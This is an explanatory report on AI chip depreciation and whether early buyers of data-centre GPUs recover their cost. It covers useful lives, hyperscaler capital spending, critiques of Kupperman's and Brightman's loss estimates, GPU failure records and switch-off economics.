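# Chip depreciation and the economics of buying AI computing early

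## AI chips, who buys them and how they earn money

AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models. They are the most expensive item in the data centres that house them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, largely on these chips and the buildings around them. Nvidia, the leading designer, has launched a faster family of chips every two years since 2020, and older chips tend to lose value as newer ones arrive. Some investors conclude that companies that buy early must lose out to those that buy later. Others think early chips earn back their price before their age matters.

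### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computing. It has thousands of simple cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) has fewer, more powerful cores that work through varied instructions. Most of the work in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which can be divided among many cores. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the gain in speed over CPUs at several orders of magnitude. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for images and video. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line named Trainium.

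Companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model. The chips run examples through it, measure how far its output falls from the right answer, and adjust billions of internal numbers (the weights) to reduce the error. They repeat these steps many times, often for weeks with thousands of chips linked together. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and the work arrives in small pieces as users send requests.

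*The AI infrastructure supercycle* (Nandlall, 2026) explains that inference has two stages, which strain a chip differently. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, much as training does. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to read the entire model from memory for each token. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for one user needs roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so with one-byte weights the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by handling many users' requests together, so that each weight read from memory serves all of them. How much better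 a newer chip is than an older one still depends on whether arithmetic or memory speed limits the job.

A generation is a family of chips released together. Nvidia's recent ones are these:

| Generation | Launched | Main data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 2020 | A100 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100, H200 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | B200, B300 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Rubin GPUs, in the Vera Rubin platform |

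The H200 and B300 are later upgrades within their generations. Customers tend to receive large numbers of a new generation's chips some months after its launch, so many owners bought their Blackwell chips in 2025 or 2026. With Rubin, Nvidia has started to split inference between different chips. According to Nandlall, it paid roughly $20 billion to license technology from the chip designer Groq and planned to ship a dedicated decoding system alongside the Rubin GPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

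### What a data centre costs and how long its parts last

Nvidia sells much of its recent hardware as whole racks. The GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell product, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, takes up less than a square metre of floor and costs about $3 million. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimated what it takes to put one of these racks to work in the United States. The table lists their figures alongside the useful lives that Alphabet uses in its accounts. Alphabet's finance chief gave those lives in October 2026, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes them.

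| Part | Cost per rack | Share | Rough life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack, including the chips | $3.00m | 67% | 6 years |
| Electrical systems | $0.53m | 12% | 7–40 years |
| Cooling and ventilation | $0.38m | 8% | 7–40 years |
| Building | $0.24m | 5% | 7–40 years |
| Land | $0.12m | 3% | does not wear out |
| Other | $0.24m | 5% | varies |
| Total | $4.50m | 100% | |

Alphabet gives one range for everything in a data centre except servers and networking. The building's shell belongs near the long end, and power and cooling equipment nearer the short end. Amazon's accounts similarly give five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear, and more than 30 for data centres. These figures are all useful lives, the years over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its books, rather than measurements of how long the equipment works.

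The rack is more than its accelerators, since the $3 million also pays for CPUs, memory and the links between the chips. The brokerage Bernstein attributes roughly 39% of the cost of an AI data centre to the GPUs alone. For the broader split between computing equipment and everything else, the estimates agree well. The research group Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, goes on computing hardware. (Per gigawatt of total facility power the cost is closer to $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads take up part of the supply.)

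Because the servers have the shortest lives, they make up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the purchase price. A separate Epoch AI model of the yearly cost of owning a one-gigawatt site converts each purchase into an annual charge that covers depreciation and a return on the money invested. The charge is 24 cents a year per dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents per dollar spent on buildings and their equipment. Applied to the Bank of Italy figures, these rates give about $720,000 a year for the rack and $180,000 for the facility around it, excluding land, so the rack accounts for two thirds of the purchase price but four fifths of the annual capital cost.

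Running costs are small by comparison. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate them at $190,000 a year per rack, a little over half of it for electricity. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, that electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nandlall finds that capital makes up 79% of the monthly cost of a server with GPUs, against 58% for an ordinary server with CPUs. An owner of AI chips has therefore committed most of the money on the day of purchase, and saves little by switching them off.

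The calculation is therefore most sensitive to the assumed life of the hardware. In Epoch AI's model, the one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Who owns the chips and how they earn

The largest owners of AI chips are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest clouds and data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the world cloud computing market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Meta builds on a comparable scale, but mainly for its own applications. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They borrow heavily to buy them. CoreWeave's capital spending in 2024 was four times its revenue, according to Burch's *Economics of the AI Build-Out*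 (2025). The remaining owners are AI developers that run their own models on their own chips, such as xAI, which makes Grok. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues described two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, as having no large data centres of their own and buying their computing from cloud companies.

These categories overlap. Alphabet, for example, rents its chips to cloud customers, uses them for its Gemini models and search engine, and has begun selling complete TPU systems to others.

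The simplest way for owners to earn money from AI chips is to rent them out by the hour. A customer pays for each hour they use each chip (a GPU-hour), with separate charges for storage and network traffic, and can stop at any time. The owner's revenue depends on the hourly price and on utilisation, the share of hours that customers pay for. The hyperscalers publish their hourly prices online, so outsiders can track them.

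Large customers more often sign contracts that commit them to a minimum spend, sometimes for several years, in return for reserved capacity and usually a discount. The terms are mostly private. While a contract runs, the customer bears the risk of falling rents instead of the owner. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors the company buys GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the duration of a customer's contract, which lowers the risk of buying too much. Its leases on buildings can run for 20 years. Neoclouds differ considerably in how long their contracts last and how few customers they depend on.

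An owner can also use the chips to run AI models and sell the output. Developers charge other businesses by the token, typically at a price per million, and charge office workers and consumers a monthly or annual subscription. Income per chip depends on the hardware, how good the model is and how efficiently it runs. A developer that rents its chips earns income the same way but has to pay rent for each GPU-hour.

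The hardest income to trace comes from improving a product that already makes money. Better models can help an advertising company choose which posts and advertisements to show, which increases its advertising sales. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, credited AI investment with "redefining what's possible" across Alphabet's business, and reported revenue growth of 17% in search and 82% in cloud. Cloud revenue consists of payments for computing and related services, though it mixes AI with ordinary hosting. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the search growth would have happened without AI. Meta has a similar difficulty with newer products. In October 2026 it told investors that Muse, its AI model, takes a great deal of computing to run. It expected Muse's cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold over the next year, and expected this to make Muse profitable once its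 revenue had grown.

Outsiders can observe prices only for rented chips, and the published prices cover only on-demand rentals. Evidence on what chips earn therefore comes largely from that part of the market.

### How much the owners spend

Capital spending by large technology companies has grown very fast. Carpinelli and colleagues put it at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Their figures cover the four largest spenders and others, including Oracle, Tesla, IBM and CoreWeave. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest alone spent over $515 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.

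The next table compares spending in the same quarter of 2025 and 2026 and gives each company's guidance, its forecast of spending for all of 2026. Most of the figures come from Fitzgerald, and the 2025 amounts for Amazon and Meta follow from the growth rates Fitzgerald reports. Microsoft's 2025 quarterly figure comes from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), and its 2026 quarterly figure comes from 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*.

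| Company | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36bn | $79bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $24bn | $51bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $35bn | $45bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $19bn | $35bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $114bn | $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

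Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Alphabet spent about $91 billion, calculated from the quarterly figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Both companies are on course to spend far more in 2026, with Alphabet's total more than doubling, and both have told investors to expect a further rise in 2027.

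These totals include more than chips. Amazon's also covers robots and satellites, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion in the latest quarter. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. Microsoft's spending has shifted towards equipment with a short life. In the third quarter of 2025, roughly half of its capital spending went on CPUs and GPUs. A year later, about 75% went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, or about $34 billion that quarter.

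Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Straight-line depreciation

A company that buys a server pays for it at once, or borrows to do so, but does not subtract the whole price from that year's profit. Accountants spread the cost over the server's useful life, and the part they charge against profit each year is the accounting depreciation. The usual method is the straight line, which charges the same amount every year:

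yearly charge = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ useful life in years

Nandlall gives the example of a server with eight H100 chips that costs $325,000. Suppose that it will fetch nothing at the end.

| | Useful life of 4 years | Useful life of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per year | $81,250 | $54,167 |
| Value left in the accounts after 2 years | $162,500 | $216,667 |
| Value left in the accounts after 4 years | $0 | $108,333 |

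The longer life cuts the yearly charge by a third, and reported profit in each of the first four years rises by the amount of that reduction. The cash paid and the total charge of $325,000 stay the same. The value left in the accounts does not depend on the server's market price at the time.

In the same example, eight chips running all year supply 70,080 GPU-hours. With $75,000 a year for power, space and upkeep added to the four-year charge, each hour costs $2.23. With the six-year charge, it costs $1.84. If customers use the chips only half the time, the cost per paid hour doubles, to $4.46 or $3.69. These figures leave out interest and any other return on the money invested in the server, so they understate what an owner has to earn.

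When spending rises quickly, straight-line depreciation also makes reported costs much lower than cash spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation on everything it already owned. It will deduct most of the cost of that quarter's servers from its profits over the following six years.

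## The argument that early buyers lose money

The case against buying early starts from the falling price of computing. Owners of last year's chips compete with owners of newer, cheaper capacity, so the rent on the older chips drops. If it drops before the chips have earned back their price, the early buyer loses money, and a rival who waited can serve the same customers at a lower cost. The argument depends on four premises, and different evidence would refute each.

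| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. A dollar buys much more computing each year. | Price-performance that barely improves, or improves only on jobs that few customers run |
| 2. Cheaper new computing pushes down the rent on installed chips. | Steady or rising rents on old chips while new ones arrive in large numbers |
| 3. Early chips do not earn back their cost before that happens. | Records of chips whose net rent has already covered their price and a normal return |
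| 4. A later entrant can buy cheaply and compete for the same customers on equal terms. | Latecomers who cannot get chips or power, who pay more for them, or whose target customers are tied to earlier sellers |

If computing gets cheaper and rents fall too, a chip loses value. This does not by itself mean that its buyer loses money, so the argument also needs the premise about payback. The premise about later entrants only compares their returns with those of early buyers. Both could profit, with the later buyer earning more, or both could lose money.

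Few people dispute that computing gets cheaper. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) find that the GB300, a Blackwell system, produces about 17 times as much output per chip as the H100 at the same numerical precision. Its total cost of ownership is only 70% higher, so it delivers about ten times the output per dollar. But they also found that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose 40% between October 2025 and May 2026, when Blackwell chips were already on the market.

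There is also some evidence that latecomers pay more. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under the company's multi-year deals. This suggests that waiting for computing to get cheaper can mean paying more if demand is high, although Anthropic was renting, so its costs don't show what a late buyer of chips would pay.

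### Kupperman's calculation

In August 2025 the fund manager Harris Kupperman, writing as Kuppy, quantified the payback premise in *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*. Kupperman started from an industry estimate that companies would spend about $400 billion on data centres that year. Spread over an average life of ten years, that spending comes to $40 billion of depreciation a year. AI revenue was then $15–20 billion a year, so the depreciation was at least twice the revenue.

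Revenue has to pay for power and staff too. Kupperman guessed that AI businesses would eventually keep 25% of their revenue after such costs, and admitted to having no real basis for the number. The revenue needed to break even is then:

$40 billion ÷ 0.25 = $160 billion a year

Investors want a return as well. A 20% return on $400 billion is another $80 billion a year, which raises the need to $480 billion:

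($40 billion + $80 billion) ÷ 0.25 = $480 billion a year

For comparison, Netflix had revenue of $39 billion in 2024. Kupperman concluded that "there never can be enough revenue" to justify the spending.

The depreciation figure does not follow from Kupperman's assumptions about how long each part lasts. The table uses a four-year life for the GPUs, the middle of the range in the post.

| Part | Share | Cost | Life | Depreciation per year |
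|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and land | 25% | $100bn | 30 years | $3bn |
| Power, cooling, wiring and racks | 40% | $160bn | 10 years | $16bn |
| GPUs | 35% | $140bn | 4 years | $35bn |
| Total | 100% | $400bn | | $54bn |

Annual depreciation totals $47 billion if the GPUs last five years and $66 billion if they last three, so $40 billion is too low throughout that range. At a 25% margin, $54 billion of depreciation requires $217 billion of revenue. The shares are also open to question, since the Bank of Italy economists attribute about two thirds of the cost to servers. With that share and a 20-year life for everything else, the yearly charge is $51 billion if servers last six years and $74 billion if they last four.

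A month later, Kupperman's *An AI Addendum* raised the estimate much further. More than two dozen people in the industry had persuaded him that cooling, racks and layouts were changing so fast that the data centres would last three to ten years at most. The addendum assumes that everything lasts three to five years and puts the revenue needed to break even at $320–480 billion a year, or about $1 trillion once the 2026 data centres are included. A life of exactly three years would give $533 billion for 2025 alone. The addendum also discloses that Kupperman's funds held bets against AI.

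This correction seems to go too far. Land does not wear out, and a grid connection is still useful after the racks are replaced. The addendum's range for the life of buildings tops out at ten years. Even if everything except the GPUs lasts only that long, and the GPUs last four years, the depreciation charge is $61 billion and the revenue needed is $244 billion.

Kupperman's 25% margin matters more than any of these asset lives. At $160 billion of revenue, it leaves $120 billion a year for costs other than depreciation. By the Bank of Italy's figures, running a data centre costs about 4% of its purchase price a year, or $17 billion for $400 billion of data centres. AI developers and application makers also have costs, but these account for less of customers' spending than Kupperman's margin implies. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* cites the research firm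 Exponential View's estimate that customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $22.5 billion reached data centre operators, $5 billion stayed with model developers and $2.5 billion with application makers.

If three quarters of revenue reaches the data centres, the sums look different:

($54 billion + $17 billion) ÷ 0.75 = about $95 billion a year to break even

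Adding Kupperman's 20% return brings it to about $200 billion. But the three-quarters share could change. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026. A developer with that margin pays chip owners much less of each dollar of revenue, unless it spends the difference on more computing.

### Revenue since the forecast

Kupperman compared the revenue from one set of chips with the depreciation of another. The revenue in mid-2025 came from chips that were already running, while most of the $40 billion in depreciation was for data centres that companies were still building. When spending is growing this fast, the comparison will look bad even if every chip eventually pays for itself.

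Exponential View instead compared revenue and depreciation in the same quarter. According to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026), AI sales outside China were $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against an estimated $21 billion of depreciation. Sales exceeded depreciation for the second quarter in a row. DeLong's $30 billion figure comes from the same research.

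The result depends heavily on a six-year life for the computing equipment, which the investor Michael Burry and others think is too long. If all $21 billion of depreciation were for computing equipment, a five-year life would raise it to $25 billion and remove the surplus. A three-year life would double it to $42 billion. Earlier shortfalls also left the industry's cumulative revenue below its cumulative depreciation, according to 李 (2026) in *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？*.

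Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Together, the two companies are selling at a rate of roughly $150 billion a year, close to what Kupperman thought the whole industry needed and could never reach.

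In August, when the two developers' combined run rate was $105 billion, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an Exponential View estimate that total generative AI revenue was approaching $200 billion a year. If other companies' sales have held steady since then, the total has probably passed the $217 billion that Kupperman's component lives imply. Kupperman's revenue forecast proved wrong in little more than a year.

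That does not settle whether data centre owners will get their money back. A run rate assumes that the latest sales will continue for a year, and actual revenue is lower. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Costs have also kept growing, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, although this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme.

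The spending to be recovered has also grown. Kupperman asked what would happen if companies spent twice as much in 2026, and the four largest spenders alone now expect to spend over $700 billion. If all of it went on AI data centres with the same mix of parts, the 2025 and 2026 sites together would cost about $150 billion a year in depreciation and $46 billion to run. If three quarters of revenue reached the data centres, customers would have to spend about $260 billion a year for the owners to break even. This figure is somewhat too high, because not all of the $700 billion is for AI and many of the 2026 sites have not opened yet. Revenue is now close to that level, but it must keep growing for owners to earn a decent return.

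Some estimates of this kind look much larger because they cover more than one year. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) doubles the roughly $750 billion hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026, to allow for a 50% margin, and gets $1.5 trillion in revenue over the whole life of the equipment. Kupperman's $160 billion is for a single year. Over the ten-year life in the original post, it adds up to $1.6 trillion, although it is based on only a little over half as much spending.

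### The Research Affiliates version

Brightman (2026) makes a version of this argument about a single chip in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, published in April 2026 by the investment firm Research Affiliates. Brightman assumes that customers rent an H100 for 60% of the hours in a year, or 5,256 hours, and calculates the chip's economic profit by subtracting three costs from the rent: running costs, depreciation of a fifth of the purchase price, and a charge for the money tied up in the chip, set at 8% of its book value at the start of the year.

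Brightman puts H100 rents at nearly $8 an hour at their 2024 peak, below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. In Brightman's account, a chip earns "substantial" returns for three years but no longer covers its full cost in the fourth. Brightman concludes that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years, compared with the five or six years that hyperscalers use in their accounts.

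Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, gives two of the yearly results. The H100 makes $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and loses $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%. Brightman measures returns against the chip's remaining value in the accounts, so both figures imply a purchase price of roughly $32,500. In this model, the second-year profit alone is more than the purchase price, even after depreciation and the 8% charge. The fourth-year loss is much smaller, so an early buyer with these results would have done very well.

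But both results rely on extreme rents. To make $36,000 in the second year, the chip would have to rent for about $8.50 an hour all year before any running costs, above the peak Brightman quotes. The rent below $1 is for the spot market, where owners sell spare hours at short notice. According to a note to the report, the hyperscalers' on-demand prices and the rental index were at $2–3 in December 2025. Each extra dollar of hourly rent adds about $5,300 a year, more than the fourth-year loss. Bloomberg News reported that an H100 still rented for almost 80% of its launch price by June 2026.

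A loss in the fourth year would not mean that the chip's economic life had ended either. Much of that loss is depreciation, which reflects money the owner has already spent and cannot recover by switching the chip off. Brightman agrees that the owner would keep the chip running, because the rent still covers the running costs.

The exception is a site that cannot get any more electricity from the grid, such as the 50-megawatt data centre in Brightman's example. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, replacing the old ones doubles the site's output on the same supply. It may then pay to remove old chips that still cover their running costs, because new ones would make better use of the power.

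Brightman also uses the three-year life to work out how much of the hyperscalers' spending adds to their stock of equipment. Of $650 billion in 2026, about $435 billion would replace value lost on existing hardware, leaving $215 billion of net investment. With a two-year life, only $125 billion would be left. Brightman calls this "capital churn", and in an interview with Tully compared the hyperscalers to supermarkets that constantly restock their shelves. The comparison makes the spending sound worse than it is, because a supermarket can profit from stock that is worthless within weeks if customers pay more for the food than it cost. A hyperscaler's profit likewise depends on what its equipment earns, which net investment doesn't measure.

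Brightman's stronger point is that each hyperscaler has reason to keep spending so as not to fall behind its competitors. If they all do, they may build so much that prices collapse, as telecom companies did with fibre in the late 1990s. Brightman (2026), in *Moat or Mirage?*, accepts that such spending can be rational even if unprofitable. The April report lists four conditions that must all hold at once for a better outcome: demand outpaces obsolescence, prices rise to cover full costs, power becomes easier to get, and competition eases. That seems too strict for an owner who already has chips running, since a shortage of power limits how much new capacity rivals can add and so helps keep rents up.

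### When a falling value means a loss

Brightman's H100 loses most of its value but still earns its owner a large profit, at least on paper. Whether a buyer loses money depends on how much the chip earns while in use and whether the buyer expected rents to fall. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and is worth nothing after four years, and the buyer expects net rent to fall steeply as better chips appear. In the first case, rent falls as expected. In the second, a much cheaper rival chip arrives unexpectedly after a year and halves the rent from then on.

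| | Net rent, expected fall | Net rent, surprise after year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Year 2 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Year 3 | $7,000 | $3,500 |
| Year 4 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $40,000 | $29,000 |
| Total minus purchase price | +$10,000 | −$1,000 |

The chip loses all $30,000 of its value in both cases. In the expected case, its net rent drops by 83% in three years, but the buyer still earns more than 10% a year on the investment. In the other case, the buyer does not recover the purchase price.

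A buyer who expects rents to fall can refuse to pay more than they expect the chip to earn. If enough buyers do the same, either chip prices must fall or early rents must be high enough to make up for lower rents later. Falling rents therefore cause losses only if they fall faster than buyers expected. Anyone buying an H100 knew from Nvidia's regular launches that a better chip was coming, but they could not know how much better it would be, how quickly it would arrive in large numbers, or how much computing customers would want by then.

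Surprises can also help the owner. Someone who bought H100s in October 2025 expecting rents to keep falling would have found seven months later that new one-year contracts paid 40% more.

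## Wear, loss of value and the accounting charge

People use "depreciation" for the wear on a chip, the fall in its value, and the yearly charge in its owner's accounts. These can proceed at very different rates. A chip in perfect working order may have lost most of its value because better ones exist, while its owner usually records the same charge every year. People who claim that AI chips last only three years often confuse these meanings.

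### How long chips physically last

The claim that data centre GPUs wear out in one to three years goes back to a single anonymous remark. In October 2024, Shilov reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet expected GPUs to last one to two years, and three at most, at the 60–70% utilisation common in cloud data centres. Shilov took the quote from Tech Fund, an investor's anonymous account on X, and could not verify who the architect was.

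Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* concludes that the architect's remarks probably came from an interview for Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Interviewees have reason to sound confident, because Tegus is then more likely to invite them back. The architect gave an opinion without failure data: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* quotes a Google spokesperson who called the remarks "inaccurate" and said the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards". Google rents out GPUs, so it had an interest in denying the claim, but it also has the failure records.

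Shilov did offer some data in support. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that work. Shilov attributes 220 of them to faults in the GPUs or their memory. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate would be:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) = 9%

Even this rate is too low to support the headline claim. If 9% of chips failed each year, three quarters would still work after three years, and more than half after six.

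The true rate is probably much lower, because an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died. Training links thousands of chips, so a fault in one can stop the whole job, which then restarts from its last saved copy. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers in a later Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs.

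In large training jobs, the owner mostly loses time to these faults. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. They raised that share to 80% with a method that restarts only the affected group of chips while the others keep running.

Records of replacements are better evidence of wear. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a research computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of the 448 chips. More than half of the errors were failed memory accesses, which faulty software can also cause. NCSA's earlier machine, Blue Waters, ran Nvidia's older K20X GPUs for more than eight years. *Blue Waters System and Component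 Reliability* (Bode, King and colleagues) found that nearly a third of its GPU failures required a new GPU and that a reboot fixed the rest. If the same proportion held for Llama 3, Shilov's 9% would become about 3%.

| Computer and chip | Number of chips | Period | Replaced | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.8% |
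| Blue Waters, K20X | 4,228 | over 8 years | 123 | 0.4% |
| Titan, K20X | 18,688 | about 4.5 years | 9,500 | 11% |

Delta ran its chips under gentle conditions, at about 40°C with liquid cooling and an average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The figures exclude the initial testing, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators replaced some hardware. Two replacements are too few to give a reliable rate for the H100.

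In one severe case, the GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran well for about two and a half years before failures climbed to around 12 a day. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues explain in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the fault was in how the manufacturer had made the card that carries the chip, and that the chip itself was sound. Heat made the problem worse, and GPUs high in a rack failed sooner than those below. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, the model Titan used, so Oak Ridge could get enough replacements for only about half of the machine. It installed many of them before the old GPUs had failed.

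*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's records and also found that reliability depended strongly on cooling. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the racks lasted at least three years. Fewer than 3% of the GPUs in Blue Waters needed replacing, although most came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's, so the same hidden defect can cause far more failures in one building than in another.

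Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set, though this is weak evidence without the failure records.

Cloud companies have also kept old GPUs in service for a long time. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's Azure scheduled its K80, P100 and P40 machines for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips came out. Its V100 machines followed in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. Microsoft installed many of the chips well after launch, so those were in service for less time, and the retirement dates don't show how many of the original chips still worked. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke, who also cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old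 TPUs running at full utilisation.

At the failure rates seen on Delta and Blue Waters, an owner would lose 2–5% of its chips in six years, far too few to determine whether buying early pays. Losses are less certain for recent chips, because an H100 draws about 700 watts and a Blackwell chip 1,000 or more, and neither has been on the market for six years. On Delta, each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as each A100, perhaps because the H100 has more than twice as much memory.

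### Loss of value

A chip's value depends on what it can still earn. Take the earlier example of a chip that costs $30,000 and whose net rent falls from $18,000 in its first year to $12,000, $7,000 and finally $3,000. After one year, a second-hand buyer who wants a 10% return would pay the discounted value of the remaining net rent:

$12,000 ÷ 1.1 + $7,000 ÷ 1.1² + $3,000 ÷ 1.1³ = about $18,900

Repeating the calculation for each year gives the chip's economic depreciation. The last column shows the accounting charge assuming a useful life of four years, the correct figure in this case.

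| | Value at end of year | Loss of value | Straight-line charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $18,900 | $11,100 | $7,500 |
| Year 2 | $8,800 | $10,100 | $7,500 |
| Year 3 | $2,700 | $6,100 | $7,500 |
| Year 4 | $0 | $2,700 | $7,500 |
| Total | | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The chip loses more than two thirds of its value in two years, even though the calculation does not include wear. Ornn Compute, which sells products for managing the risk of falling GPU prices, likewise attributes most of the loss in value of real chips to new technology. An old A100 answers a single request more slowly than a new chip, but it can still be cheap for large batches of work when nobody is waiting for the results.

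Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes three values of a chip: what it earns in its owner's business, what a buyer would pay for it, and its replacement cost, which is the price of the same computing power bought new. These values can differ widely. For example, a chip that ranks advertisements for Meta may earn a great deal there but sell for little, because the market for used AI chips is thin. Replacement cost measures obsolescence most directly, but a chip that would be cheap to replace can still earn its owner a good income.

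### When to switch a chip off

Brightman includes the purchase price as a cost when estimating the H100's economic life at three years. An owner deciding whether to switch a chip off can ignore that price because it has already been paid.

An owner with power and space to spare should keep a chip running as long as:

hourly rent × utilisation > cash cost per hour

If the chip can be resold, the owner should also compare its future net rent with its current resale price. This comparison usually makes little difference for an old chip in a thin market.

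The cash cost varies widely between sites. Nandlall's server with eight H100s costs $75,000 a year for power, space and upkeep, or $1.07 per chip per hour. The Bank of Italy's estimate for a Blackwell rack comes to about $0.30 per GPU per hour, excluding building rent. An A100 draws less power than either chip, so $0.40 an hour is plausible at an efficient site.

Suppose an A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, rents for $1.20, and has customers for 60% of the hours in a year. It brings in an average of $0.72 an hour and leaves $0.32 after running costs, or about $2,800 a year. If its owner paid $15,000 and spreads the cost over five years, the accounts show an annual charge of $3,000 and a loss of about $200. Switching the chip off would increase the loss to $3,000. At the same utilisation, the owner would do better to shut it down only if the rent fell below $0.67 an hour.

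At a site that cannot get more electricity, such as the one in Brightman's example, an old chip is worth keeping only if it earns more per kilowatt than a new one would after subtracting the cost of buying the new one. Goedecke roughly estimates that the B100, an early Blackwell chip, does about five times the work of an A100 on twice the power. One B100 could therefore replace two A100s on the same power.

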